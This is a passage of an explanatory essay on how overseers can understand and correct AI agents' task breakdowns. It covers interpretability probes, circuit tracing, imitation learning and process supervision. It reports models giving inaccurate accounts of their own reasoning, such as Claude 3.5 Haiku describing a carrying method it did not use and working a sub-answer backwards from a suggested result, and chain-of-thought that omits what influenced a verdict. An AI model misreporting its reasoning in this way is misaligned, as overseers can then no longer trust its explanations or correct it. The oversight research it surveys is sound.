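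A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one for drop-outs, a researcher would collect the list of activations, a, from reports with many drop-outs and reports with few, then find weights w and a constant b so that w·a + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. If the probe gives a positive result for the drug trial, the model's activations carry information about the drop-outs even though its four checks omit them. Probes take little compute to run, and OpenAI uses them as the first screen when it monitors agents, according to NDTV Profit's report *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

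But a researcher has to know what to look for before building a probe, and a statistician who never thought of drop-outs won't collect the examples needed to train one. A probe can also detect information that the model holds but doesn't use, so a positive result doesn't show that the drop-outs affected the verdict.

Sparse autoencoders avoid the need for labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many possible "features", only a few of which are active at once. It first computes the features, f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from them, â = W_d f + b_d. Training minimises

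‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. This could in principle turn up a feature for missing patients that nobody had thought to look for, but someone still has to recognise what the passages have in common.

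Circuit tracing goes further by estimating how features affect one another. Researchers replace parts of the model with such features, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and to the output. This produces a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer. The graph is a hypothesis about the model, which researchers test by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

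Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used circuit tracing on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace showed that features for Texas became active first and then contributed to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had split the question into two steps that nobody had written and that didn't appear in its output.

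In another case, the researchers traced why the model chose its next question, which is very close to an overseer asking why an agent chose a subtask. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested disturbed vision. In the graph, the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named, and those features led to its other signs. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. This confirmed that the pre-eclampsia features had caused the model's original choice.

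### A method that the model describes but does not use

In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it had added two numbers. The researchers asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The circuit used a quite different method. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5, without carrying a 1 at any step.

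Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learnt to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learnt to do addition by getting sums right. Nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method. Nisbett and Wilson thought much the same of people's explanations of their own behaviour.

An overseer who believed the model's explanation would correct the wrong thing. Suppose the model's answers are sometimes off by exactly ten. The schoolbook account points to a forgotten carry, so the overseer might reasonably tell the model to check its carrying. But the model's real process has no carrying step to check, and the likelier cause is a poor estimate of the sum's size, which could put the answer nearer to 85 or 105. The instruction might still help if it makes the model write the sum out in columns, but that would replace the model's original breakdown of the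 task rather than repair it.

Circuit tracing also showed that the model had worked out one sub-answer backwards. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. It wrote that the value was 0.8, which gives exactly 4 when multiplied by five, and the trace showed that it had derived 0.8 from the suggested answer. Someone reading only the text would see two ordinary steps leading to an answer. The equivalent in a drug-trial review would be an agent that decides the result is trustworthy and then fills in whichever sub-answers support it.

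### Where these methods fall short

Sparse autoencoders have done less well at practical tasks than many researchers hoped. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request absent from the training data. Ordinary probes did very well, but detectors built on sparse autoencoder features did worse, and retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team reduced its work on the method, though it still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploring data.

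This test involved detecting something the researchers had already named and labelled, which is the task probes do best. It is weaker evidence against using features to discover something unexpected. But for an overseer who already suspects the manufacturer's summary, a probe is probably the better tool as well as the simpler one.

Circuit accounts are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features reconstruct the activations imperfectly, so some of the computation is left unexplained. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to use at each point. Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. A trial report has thousands of words, and an agent may take dozens of steps to read it.

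Omissions are also difficult to explain, because a circuit graph contains only the active features that contributed to the output. If the model leaves out a check on drop-outs, the cause may be a feature that something else suppressed, which the graph won't show. To find it, the researchers would have to compare the graph with one from a similar prompt in which the model does include the check. Interpretability therefore has the same limitation as a log of the agent's actions, which doesn't show what was left out, though an overseer who can construct the second prompt has some chance of getting round it.

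Even a correct account of where a computation happens may not show how to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues studied a technique that other researchers had developed to find the layers of a model most important for recalling a fact, and had used to choose where to edit. They found that the technique's results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers it had not picked out.

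*AxBench* (2025) compared methods for making a model's output reflect a chosen concept, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that altered the model's internals. So even an overseer who traces an omission to a particular feature inside the model may do best to correct it with a written instruction, such as "Ask how many patients left each group, and why."

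The pre-eclampsia experiment is consistent with this. Suppressing a feature changed the model's answer to one prompt, which was enough to confirm a cause. A correction also has to work on other prompts and leave the model's good behaviour unchanged, and an experiment on a single prompt can't establish either.

### When the internals do teach people something

Researchers have explained some narrow behaviours much more fully. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. The researchers found how the model represents the count and compares it with the width. By changing these representations, they altered where the model expected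 the line to end. Their explanation was also complete enough to predict which strings of characters would disrupt the counting, although the task is far simpler than reviewing a trial.

People can also learn from a model's internals without putting what they learn into words. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, so it may use ideas that people have no names for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

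When AlphaZero searches for a move, it considers promising lines of play and rejects weaker ones. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that separated the line it preferred from the alternatives, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They then applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero played positions involving the concept better after training on examples of it. The second favoured concepts that described AlphaZero's games better than they described games between people.

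Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied such positions together with AlphaZero's chosen moves, and tried to solve new positions built on the same concepts. They received no verbal definition of any concept and had to learn from the examples. All four did better in the final stage than in the first.

The study had only four players, and without a comparison group it is hard to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. Chess also has advantages that most work lacks. AlphaZero's strength was beyond dispute, so the players had good reason to study moves that looked strange, and the researchers could mark every answer. If a drug-trial agent sorts reports in an unfamiliar way, it might have found something real or learnt a quirk of its training data.

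The experiment still suggests that an overseer can sometimes learn a missing concept from well-chosen examples, which bears on Dai's worry that an overseer may lack the concepts to understand an agent. For the drug trial, a researcher could find a direction in the agent's activations that separates trials it treats as sound from those it treats as doubtful, and show a statistician the clearest cases on each side. The statistician might recognise a pattern such as unequal drop-outs, or might learn to spot the cases without being able to say what they share.

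### What the overseer can infer about the drug trial

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the manufacturer's summary influenced the agent's verdict, then reads the agent's chain of thought and finds no mention of the summary. If an influenced agent mentions the influence 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, and an uninfluenced agent never does, the probability falls only to 43%. If an influenced agent mentions it 80% of the time, the probability falls to 17%. To interpret the missing mention, the overseer needs some estimate of how often this agent mentions what affects it.

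If the chain of thought does mention the summary, that is a promising explanation but still needs testing, because models also name factors that made no difference. The overseer can test it by deleting the summary and rerunning the agent several times. If the results conflict with the stated reason, the overseer should go by the reruns, since they measure the summary's effect on the verdict. The reruns may still miss a second factor that would have produced the same verdict without the summary.

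A probe can help show whether the agent registered the 300 missing patients at all. If a reliable probe finds no trace of them, the agent may have failed to read that part of the report, and the overseer should look at how it reads. If the probe does find them, the agent had the information and didn't act on it, so having it reread the report is unlikely to help.

A circuit graph could in principle show what the agent did with that information, but the overseer should treat it as a guess until someone has changed the features and seen the verdict change as predicted. This testing will be too slow for most overseers, and many won't have access to the model's internals. They can still compare the agent's behaviour with what a competent statistician would do and correct the difference, even if they don't know its cause.

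## Correcting by showing the agent what to do

A statistician who can't say what is wrong with the agent's four checks can still review the drug trial properly and let the agent learn from the record, without either of them giving a reason. Researchers call this imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. To correct the agent's task breakdown, the statistician could train it to predict which subtask they chose next, given the trial report and the checks completed so far.

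### Why small copying errors add up

A cloned agent learns only from situations that the expert reached, and its own mistakes can take it elsewhere. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the agent goes wrong with probability e in situations like the expert's. After a mistake at step t, the agent may be in a situation the expert never faced. It has no examples to follow there, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong as well, and the mistake costs T − t + 1 in total. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most e, so the expected cost is at most

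e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2

The loss can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum above comes to about 5 and their simpler bound to 10. If the agent's mistakes had no effect on later steps, the loss would be only 0.1.

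Some tasks do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous answer, so one error can lead to many more. For the same e and T, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

The researchers saw the same thing in two video games. In one, a program learnt to steer a kart by copying a human player on a track floating in space. More laps of demonstration didn't make it fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In the other, a program that copied an expert *Super Mario Bros.* player kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the program had no example of what to do when it was already touching an obstacle.

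The drug-trial agent could get stuck in a similar way. A careful statistician's records won't include a review in which someone is about to give a verdict after doing every check except the one for drop-outs. If the agent skips that check, it will have no example of someone going back to do it.

### Labelling the situations the agent reaches

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples by letting the agent make its mistakes:

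1. The expert does the task, and a first agent trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The agent does the task itself. In some versions, the expert chooses a share of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor agent doesn't spend all its time in irrelevant situations.
3. For every situation that came up, the expert labels the action they would have taken.
4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and a new agent trains on the whole collection.
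5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The designers then keep whichever agent does best in a separate test.

The statistician would open the agent's half-finished review, see that the agent was about to give a verdict, and enter "ask how many patients left each group" as the next subtask. They wouldn't have to explain the subtask or find out why the agent had left it out.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled moments. The kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent learnt to free itself from obstacles because it had got stuck against them during training and received labels there. The expert in that game was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, which could label thousands of moments without tiring.

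DAgger also has a better theoretical bound. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's extra cost, compared with the expert's, is then at most

ueT + a constant that doesn't grow with T

With e = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 1, the first term is 0.1, compared with 10 for behavioural cloning. A small u means mistakes are easy to recover from. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, which would raise the term to 10.

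This comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it should because e is measured differently in the two bounds. For cloning, e is the error rate in situations the expert reached, while for DAgger it is the error rate in situations the successive agents reached, which are more varied and probably harder. An agent that achieves an error rate of 0.001 in the expert's situations may not achieve it in the agents' situations.

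The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to label any situation the agent gets into, however strange. Some model of the kind being trained must be able to make few errors across all those situations, or e will be large. The proof assumes that the training loss has a property called strong convexity, which held for the simple linear models in these games but generally doesn't hold for neural networks. Training must run for a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, or more if each round has only a few runs, and the guarantee is only that one of the agents produced along the way will be good. The bound is also relative to the expert's performance, so a statistician who always forgets drop-outs will train an agent that forgets them too.

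### Working out what the expert is aiming for

An expert's behaviour also contains information about their goals. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that they could drive competently but didn't think they could write a formula for driving well, with exact weights for keeping a safe distance, staying away from the kerb and not changing lanes too often. Such a formula is called a reward function. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

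The designer first describes a situation s with a list of numbers, φ(s), for features such as whether the car has hit something and which lane it is in. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. They then measure the average amount of each feature that a driver accumulates over a run, counting later moments slightly less. If these averages are μ, the driver's expected total reward is w·μ.

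An agent with the same averages as the expert therefore earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. If its averages are within a distance ε of the expert's, its reward is within ε too, as long as the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1. So the agent can do well without anyone knowing what the expert valued. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any agent and measure its feature averages.
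2. Find the weights on which the expert beats every agent so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a new agent to do as well as possible on those weights, measure its averages and go back to step 2.

Suppose the only feature is being in the right lane. The expert is there 60% of the time and the first agent 20%. Rewarding the right lane puts the expert furthest ahead of the first agent, so the second agent trains on that reward and stays in the right lane 100% of the time. Now no reward weight scores the expert above both agents, and the search stops. Choosing between the two agents at random before each run gives an average of 60%. Alternatively, the designer can look through the agents and pick one that drives acceptably.

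Abbeel and Ng tried this on a simulated motorway with 15 features and two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. In the careful style, the demonstrator spent about 60% of the time in the right lane, 20% in the middle and 13% in the left, and the program that learnt from it spent about 60%, 23% and 9%. In another style, the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible, and the program learnt that too. In a separate test on a large grid, the method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than programs that copied actions directly.

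The weights it finds may still be quite unlike the expert's, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every behaviour scores the same. Doubling every weight leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Two features that always occur together are more troublesome. If the statistician distrusts ten trials, and all ten had unequal drop-outs between groups and were paid for by the manufacturer, a penalty on either feature would explain the verdicts.

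Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may not recover the true reward. Their guarantee holds even if it doesn't, but only in the setting where the expert gave the demonstrations. A later method, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deals with the ambiguity by choosing the least committed probability distribution over behaviour that still matches the expert's feature averages. This gives a definite answer but adds no information about which of two paired features the expert cared about.

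The designer also has to supply the features, which is awkward when the overseer's knowledge is tacit. The statistician doesn't have to give reasons for a verdict, but somebody has to list every feature those reasons might involve. If nobody lists drop-outs, and no listed feature is a proxy for them, no set of weights can express a concern about them.

### Correcting the choice of subtask

Labelling every action in a long task is slow, and it is wasteful if the agent has only chosen the wrong subtask. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with a high-level policy that chooses subgoals and a low-level policy for carrying out each one. (A policy is a rule, usually learnt, for choosing what to do in each situation.) To leave a building, for example, the agent might choose "go to the elevator", "take the elevator down" and "walk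 out", each of which takes many small movements.

In their version of DAgger, the expert gives feedback like this:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, and the expert checks only whether it succeeded. If it did, the expert does nothing more.
2. If it failed, the expert labels the right subgoal at each point where the agent had to choose one.
3. The expert then goes through the agent's subgoals in order. Where the agent chose correctly, they check whether it achieved the subgoal.
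4. At the first correct subgoal that the agent failed to achieve, the expert labels the individual actions. If the agent chose a wrong subgoal before that point, the expert labels no actions at all.

This resembles the top-down search for a faulty subtask, except that each check also produces training data. When a subgoal is wrong, the expert doesn't label the actions under it, because practice at the wrong task would be wasted. In the drug trial, the statistician would see the wrong verdict, mark the point where the agent should have asked about drop-outs, and leave its statistical calculations alone.

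Le and colleagues calculate how much work this saves. Suppose checking a subgoal takes one unit of effort and labelling takes one unit per subgoal or action. A failed run of ten subgoals with ten actions each needs at most 10 units to label the subgoals, 10 to check them and 10 to label the actions of the one that failed. That is 30 units, compared with 100 for labelling all 100 actions. With 100 subgoals of 100 actions each, it is 300 compared with 10,000. When a run has as many subgoals as each subgoal has actions, the ratio between the two totals grows with the square root of the number of actions. These figures compare worst-case limits and leave out the effort of checking whether each run succeeded, which both methods share.

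The researchers tested the method on mazes of 16 rooms with lava to avoid. Each subgoal was to reach either the target or the next room to the north, south, east or west. The agent succeeded on almost 100% of new mazes after fewer than 1,000 training runs, and needed only a fraction of the action labels that ordinary DAgger used. Most of those labels came early, and once the agent could move between rooms reliably, the expert mainly corrected its choice of room. The expert was a program that calculated the best route, so the experiment measured the number of labels and didn't test whether people find subgoals easier to judge.

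An overseer may also be able to correct how an agent breaks down a task without being able to carry out the steps. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Le and colleagues had an expert supply only the order of four subgoals: reach a staircase, fetch a key, return and open a door. Simple detectors registered when the agent had reached each landmark, and the agent learnt the movements by trial and error, so the expert didn't need to be able to play the game. In 100 attempts, the agent learnt the first three subgoals 81 times, though almost half the attempts ran out of training time on the last. A comparison program that had to learn which subgoals to choose by trial and error never learnt to fetch the key. It often chose bad subgoals, and what it learnt while pursuing them interfered with what it needed to learn for good ones.

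In both experiments, the researchers fixed the list of possible subgoals in advance. An expert could correct a wrong choice from the list but couldn't add to it. So if "count the drop-outs" isn't on the agent's list, an expert using this procedure can't ask for it. An agent that writes its subtasks in ordinary language can accept a new one, but it also has to be able to carry it out.

### Taking the controls

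DAgger asks an expert to supply actions that may never be carried out, which suits a planning program better than a human driver. A driver judges how far to turn the wheel partly by feeling the car respond. If the car is following the agent instead, or control switches between them at random, the wheel seems to lag, and the driver may overcorrect and produce bad labels. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to step in. The agent drives until the person thinks the car is unsafe. The person then takes over by turning the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the person's actions during these recoveries become new training data.

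The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues started each method with the same agent, cloned from 10,000 labelled moments, then added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the agent that learnt from takeovers improved faster and more steadily than the others. Ordinary DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the agent was in control more of the time. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag made the labels worse, but they did not test this directly.

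The researchers also tried the methods in a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned driver collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger driver collided once and left the road once, and the driver trained on takeovers did neither. The researchers say this was too little driving to show a statistically significant difference.

A takeover also shows when the person lost confidence. The agent in this study was a group of neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues recorded how much the networks disagreed at the moment of each takeover. They averaged the last quarter of these records to get a threshold for danger. When they started the trained agent in situations above the threshold, it had about 7.5 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.6 in situations below it. The drivers never had to explain what worried them, yet their takeovers helped predict where the agent would do badly.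 An overseer could use a similar threshold to decide which of an agent's plans to read closely, though Kelly and colleagues did not test this.

### Spoken corrections and takeovers on robots

An overseer can correct a robot's choice of subtask by speaking. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) describes a two-armed robot whose high-level policy chooses language commands that a low-level policy carries out. When the high-level policy chooses badly, a person says what to do instead. The robot can respond immediately, and the high-level policy later trains on the corrections. On three long tasks, this training raised the success rate by 20% over the original system, with no other new supervision.

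Even when a person corrected the robot's choice of commands as it worked, making its high-level choices close to ideal, its performance was far from perfect and not much better than that of the retrained system working alone. The researchers concluded that most further gains would have to come from the low-level policy, which had to interpret and carry out many different commands. An overseer can use the same comparison to test an agent. If the agent still fails when a person chooses every subtask, the way it breaks down the task isn't the only problem.

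More recent robots combine human corrections with their own practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence that takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It writes its next subtask in words, for example "pick up the coffee cup", and then produces the arm movements. Training on a particular task goes as follows:

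1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control to prevent or repair a mistake.
2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain before success, with a heavy penalty for attempts that fail.
3. This second model tags each action according to whether it brought success closer than expected. If the prediction falls from 50 steps to 30 over ten steps, the robot has gained ten steps. If it rises to 55, the robot has lost 15. Human corrections always get a positive tag.
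4. The robot's model trains on everything, tags included. When it works, its input includes the positive tag, which makes it produce the better kind of action.

In each of two rounds of training, the robot made 600 attempts to assemble cardboard boxes alone and 360 with human takeovers. The number of boxes it completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. It then folded and labelled boxes within the time limit about 90% of the time. On two harder tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, training on the robot's own attempts and on corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

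These results don't show how much the takeovers contributed. In a separate test, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts 50% faster after two rounds with no human corrections. In another, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, but two rounds of 600 attempts, also without corrections, brought its success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, and don't expect them to improve finer points such as speed.

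The tags also affect only how the robot moves, not which subtask it chooses, because each tag in the training data comes after the written subtask and before the movements. A robot that picks the wrong subtask but carries it out smoothly would need a different correction, closer to the spoken ones.

### How showing goes wrong

A person who takes over too late can teach the agent the wrong lesson. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit tasks where a person can't spot danger and react quickly. The method also records only what happens after the person takes control, so the decision that caused the trouble gets no label. If the statistician steps in when the agent starts writing its verdict, the agent may learn to add a question about drop-outs at the last moment, while its plans still leave the question out. That is good enough for a written review, but not if the agent acts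 on its plan as it goes and has already told a hospital that the drug works.

Amin and colleagues' method can partly make up for a late takeover because the training data can include the whole attempt. If the predicted number of remaining steps rose before the person stepped in, the method can give the earlier actions a negative tag. But neither method corrects a mistake that nobody notices and that doesn't affect the recorded outcome.

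Experts also contradict themselves. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people act on their memories as well as on what is in front of them, so they may respond differently when they meet the same situation twice. If a driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a simple model that averages their steering will drive straight into it. Statisticians may reasonably disagree about the order of their checks, and an agent that copies part of each one's sequence could repeat one check and miss another.

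Amin and colleagues tag every human correction as positive, which makes this problem harder to catch. They say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but also that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. When an operator makes a clumsy correction, the robot learns from it as a good example.

A label also shows what to do without showing which feature of the situation called for it. Suppose the agent reviews a trial that the manufacturer paid for, in which more participants dropped out of one group than the other, and the statistician adds a question about drop-outs to the review. The agent could learn any of three rules from this. The table shows what each rule would lead it to do with other reports.

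| Rule the agent might learn | Manufacturer paid, groups shrank unequally | Public funding, groups shrank unequally | Public funding, final group sizes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask about drop-outs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Ask when the manufacturer paid | Asks | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
| Ask when the reported group sizes differ | Asks | Asks | Doesn't ask |

However many reports like the first the statistician labels, the labels will fit all three rules equally well. A label on the second report would contradict the rule about funding, and a label on the third would contradict both wrong rules. DAgger can therefore correct the agent without anyone knowing which rule it had learnt, but only if reports like the second and third come up while the statistician is still labelling. Otherwise the agent may keep using a wrong rule in its later work, a failure that researchers call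 causal confusion.

Sometimes the agent doesn't have access to the feature that mattered. Kelly and colleagues point out that a human driver has many sources of information that the agent lacks. Similarly, a statistician might ask about drop-outs because they remember that this manufacturer concealed some in an earlier trial. The agent sees only the current report, so however many demonstrations it gets, it can't learn the real rule and can only learn to use something in the report that happens to correlate with it.

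## Correcting by scoring the agent's steps

To teach an agent by demonstration, a statistician has to carry out the review, or at least supply the next step. To score the agent, they only have to read what it did and mark each step right or wrong. Researchers call this "process supervision". Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so the agent would learn that its verdict on the drug trial was wrong, but not which step caused the error.

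### From marks to training

People can't mark every step an agent will ever take, so developers train a second model, a process reward model, to predict the marks:

1. The agent produces many pieces of work, divided into steps.
2. People mark each step 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The reward model reads each piece of work and predicts, at the end of every step, how likely that step is to be right. Training adjusts it to bring the predictions closer to the marks.
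4. The developers use its predictions to score new work that nobody has marked.

In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), the model makes its prediction at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each step and trains on all the steps of a solution together. A common penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct mark. When a person marks a step as wrong, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or 2.3, if the model gave the step a 90% chance of being right, and −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if it gave the step a 20% chance.

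Developers can use the scores to choose among several attempts by the agent. For example, they can have it write eight reviews and keep the one with the best scores, which leaves the agent unchanged. They can also train the agent on the scores, using reinforcement learning to make high-scoring steps more likely.

In both cases, overseers need a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a review has 20 steps and each is 98% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole review is right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If errors tend to occur together, it could be as high as 98%. If no review ever contains two errors, it is 60%. The average score is 98% in every case, so an overseer who treats the average as the chance that the whole review is right will be too confident.

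Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, shows that the same problem affects training. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. Of 50 solutions a language model wrote to school mathematics problems, 16% had at least 80% of their steps right but reached a wrong answer. But rewarding only perfect runs gives a weak agent little to learn from, because it almost never produces one. Emadi suggests rewarding the number of correct steps at first, then gradually shifting the reward to fully correct runs.

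A reward model also scores only the steps the agent lists. The agent's four checks on the drug trial could each score 98%, which multiplies to about 92% for the whole list, even though the check on drop-outs is missing. To penalise the omission, the statistician has to mark the decision to stop as a separate step. That step, "Give the verdict now", is wrong because the agent hasn't checked the drop-outs, even though all the earlier steps were right.

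### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on school mathematics problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Outcome supervision gave about as many correct final answers and needed less labelling. But some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and reducing these required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Compared with earlier work, their best results cut the share of wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct-answer solutions containing a reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%.

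Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People marked about 800,000 individual steps, and the researchers trained a process reward model to predict the marks. They then had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the reward model to choose one. Its choices were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts this gain at about 8% in relative terms.

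The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. Step labels did little for final answers in the first study, where the problems were easy, and more in the second, where the problems were hard and the reward model had to pick from a very large pool. Both studies used language models that are now old and tested them on mathematics, where a person can usually say whether a step is right. But a subtask such as "ask whether the assignment was random" is neither right nor wrong without the rest of the plan.

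### When outcomes might be enough

Step labels are expensive, so researchers have asked whether a learner could infer which steps were good from outcomes alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that it can under certain conditions, using only moderately more examples.

Their learner has records of N finished runs, each with H steps and a total reward R, and looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. It chooses the reward model r̂ that minimises

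Σ [r̂(step 1) + … + r̂(step H) − R]²

where the sum covers all the runs. When a new agent works differently from the recorded one, the error in its predicted reward is at most roughly

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

Here M is the number of reward models the learner chooses among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new agent takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded agent did. If C stays the same, runs that are twice as long need eight times as many examples for the same guarantee.

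A run's total can be right even when the scores for its steps are wrong. For example, the learner might credit one step with 0.1 too much and the next with 0.1 too little. The proof relies on having many runs that reach the same situation by different routes and leave it by different routes, because the errors then can't cancel in every combination.

The amount of mixing depends on what counts as the same situation. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two options at random at each of 20 steps, and the new agent always takes the first. If a situation is just the step number, about half the recorded runs contain the new agent's choice at any given step, so C is 2. If a situation includes everything the agent has done so far, only about one recorded run in a million matches the new agent through the last step, and C is 2²⁰. The second case applies to a language model, because its situation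 is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage then essentially becomes coverage of whole runs, which can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

A popular way to label steps without people is to restart the agent after a step and count how often it succeeds. Using that success rate as the step's score can reward the wrong choice. Suppose an agent can start a review from the patient records or from the published summary. From the records, its next step is right half the time, and if it is right, the verdict is always correct. From the summary, the verdict is correct 80% of the time whatever the agent does next. Adding the success rates after each of the two steps gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the good route through the records and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for the summary, so training would favour the summary.

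Jia and colleagues prove that scoring each step's *advantage* avoids this. A step's advantage is the success rate after it minus the agent's average success rate from the situation before it. If the agent picks its starting point at random, it averages 65%. The good route through the records then loses 0.15 on the first step but gains 0.5 on the next, for a total of 0.35. The route through the summary gains 0.15 and then 0, for a total of 0.15.

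### How far apart inspections can be

Emadi starts from a different picture, taken from factories as well as AI, in which a product passes through many stages and gets a single pass or fail at the end. If an early step goes wrong, each later step blurs the evidence, because sound and faulty work can lead to the same next state. Let η be the largest share of the difference that survives one step, and let Δ² be the size of the difference when the fault occurs. To tell from outcomes whether a step d steps before the end was faulty, with total error ε, a learner needs at least

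n = (1 − ε)² / (η^d × Δ²)

runs. For example, if every later step has a 10% chance of spoiling sound work and the same chance of repairing faulty work, η is 0.64. The number of runs needed then grows by more than half with every extra step.

The formula also gives how far back outcomes can reveal faults for a given number of runs. With a million runs and Δ² = 0.1, the limit is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7. Restarting the agent many times from the same point adds little information because the new runs tend to make the same mistakes. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 restarts provide only about as much information as five independent ones.

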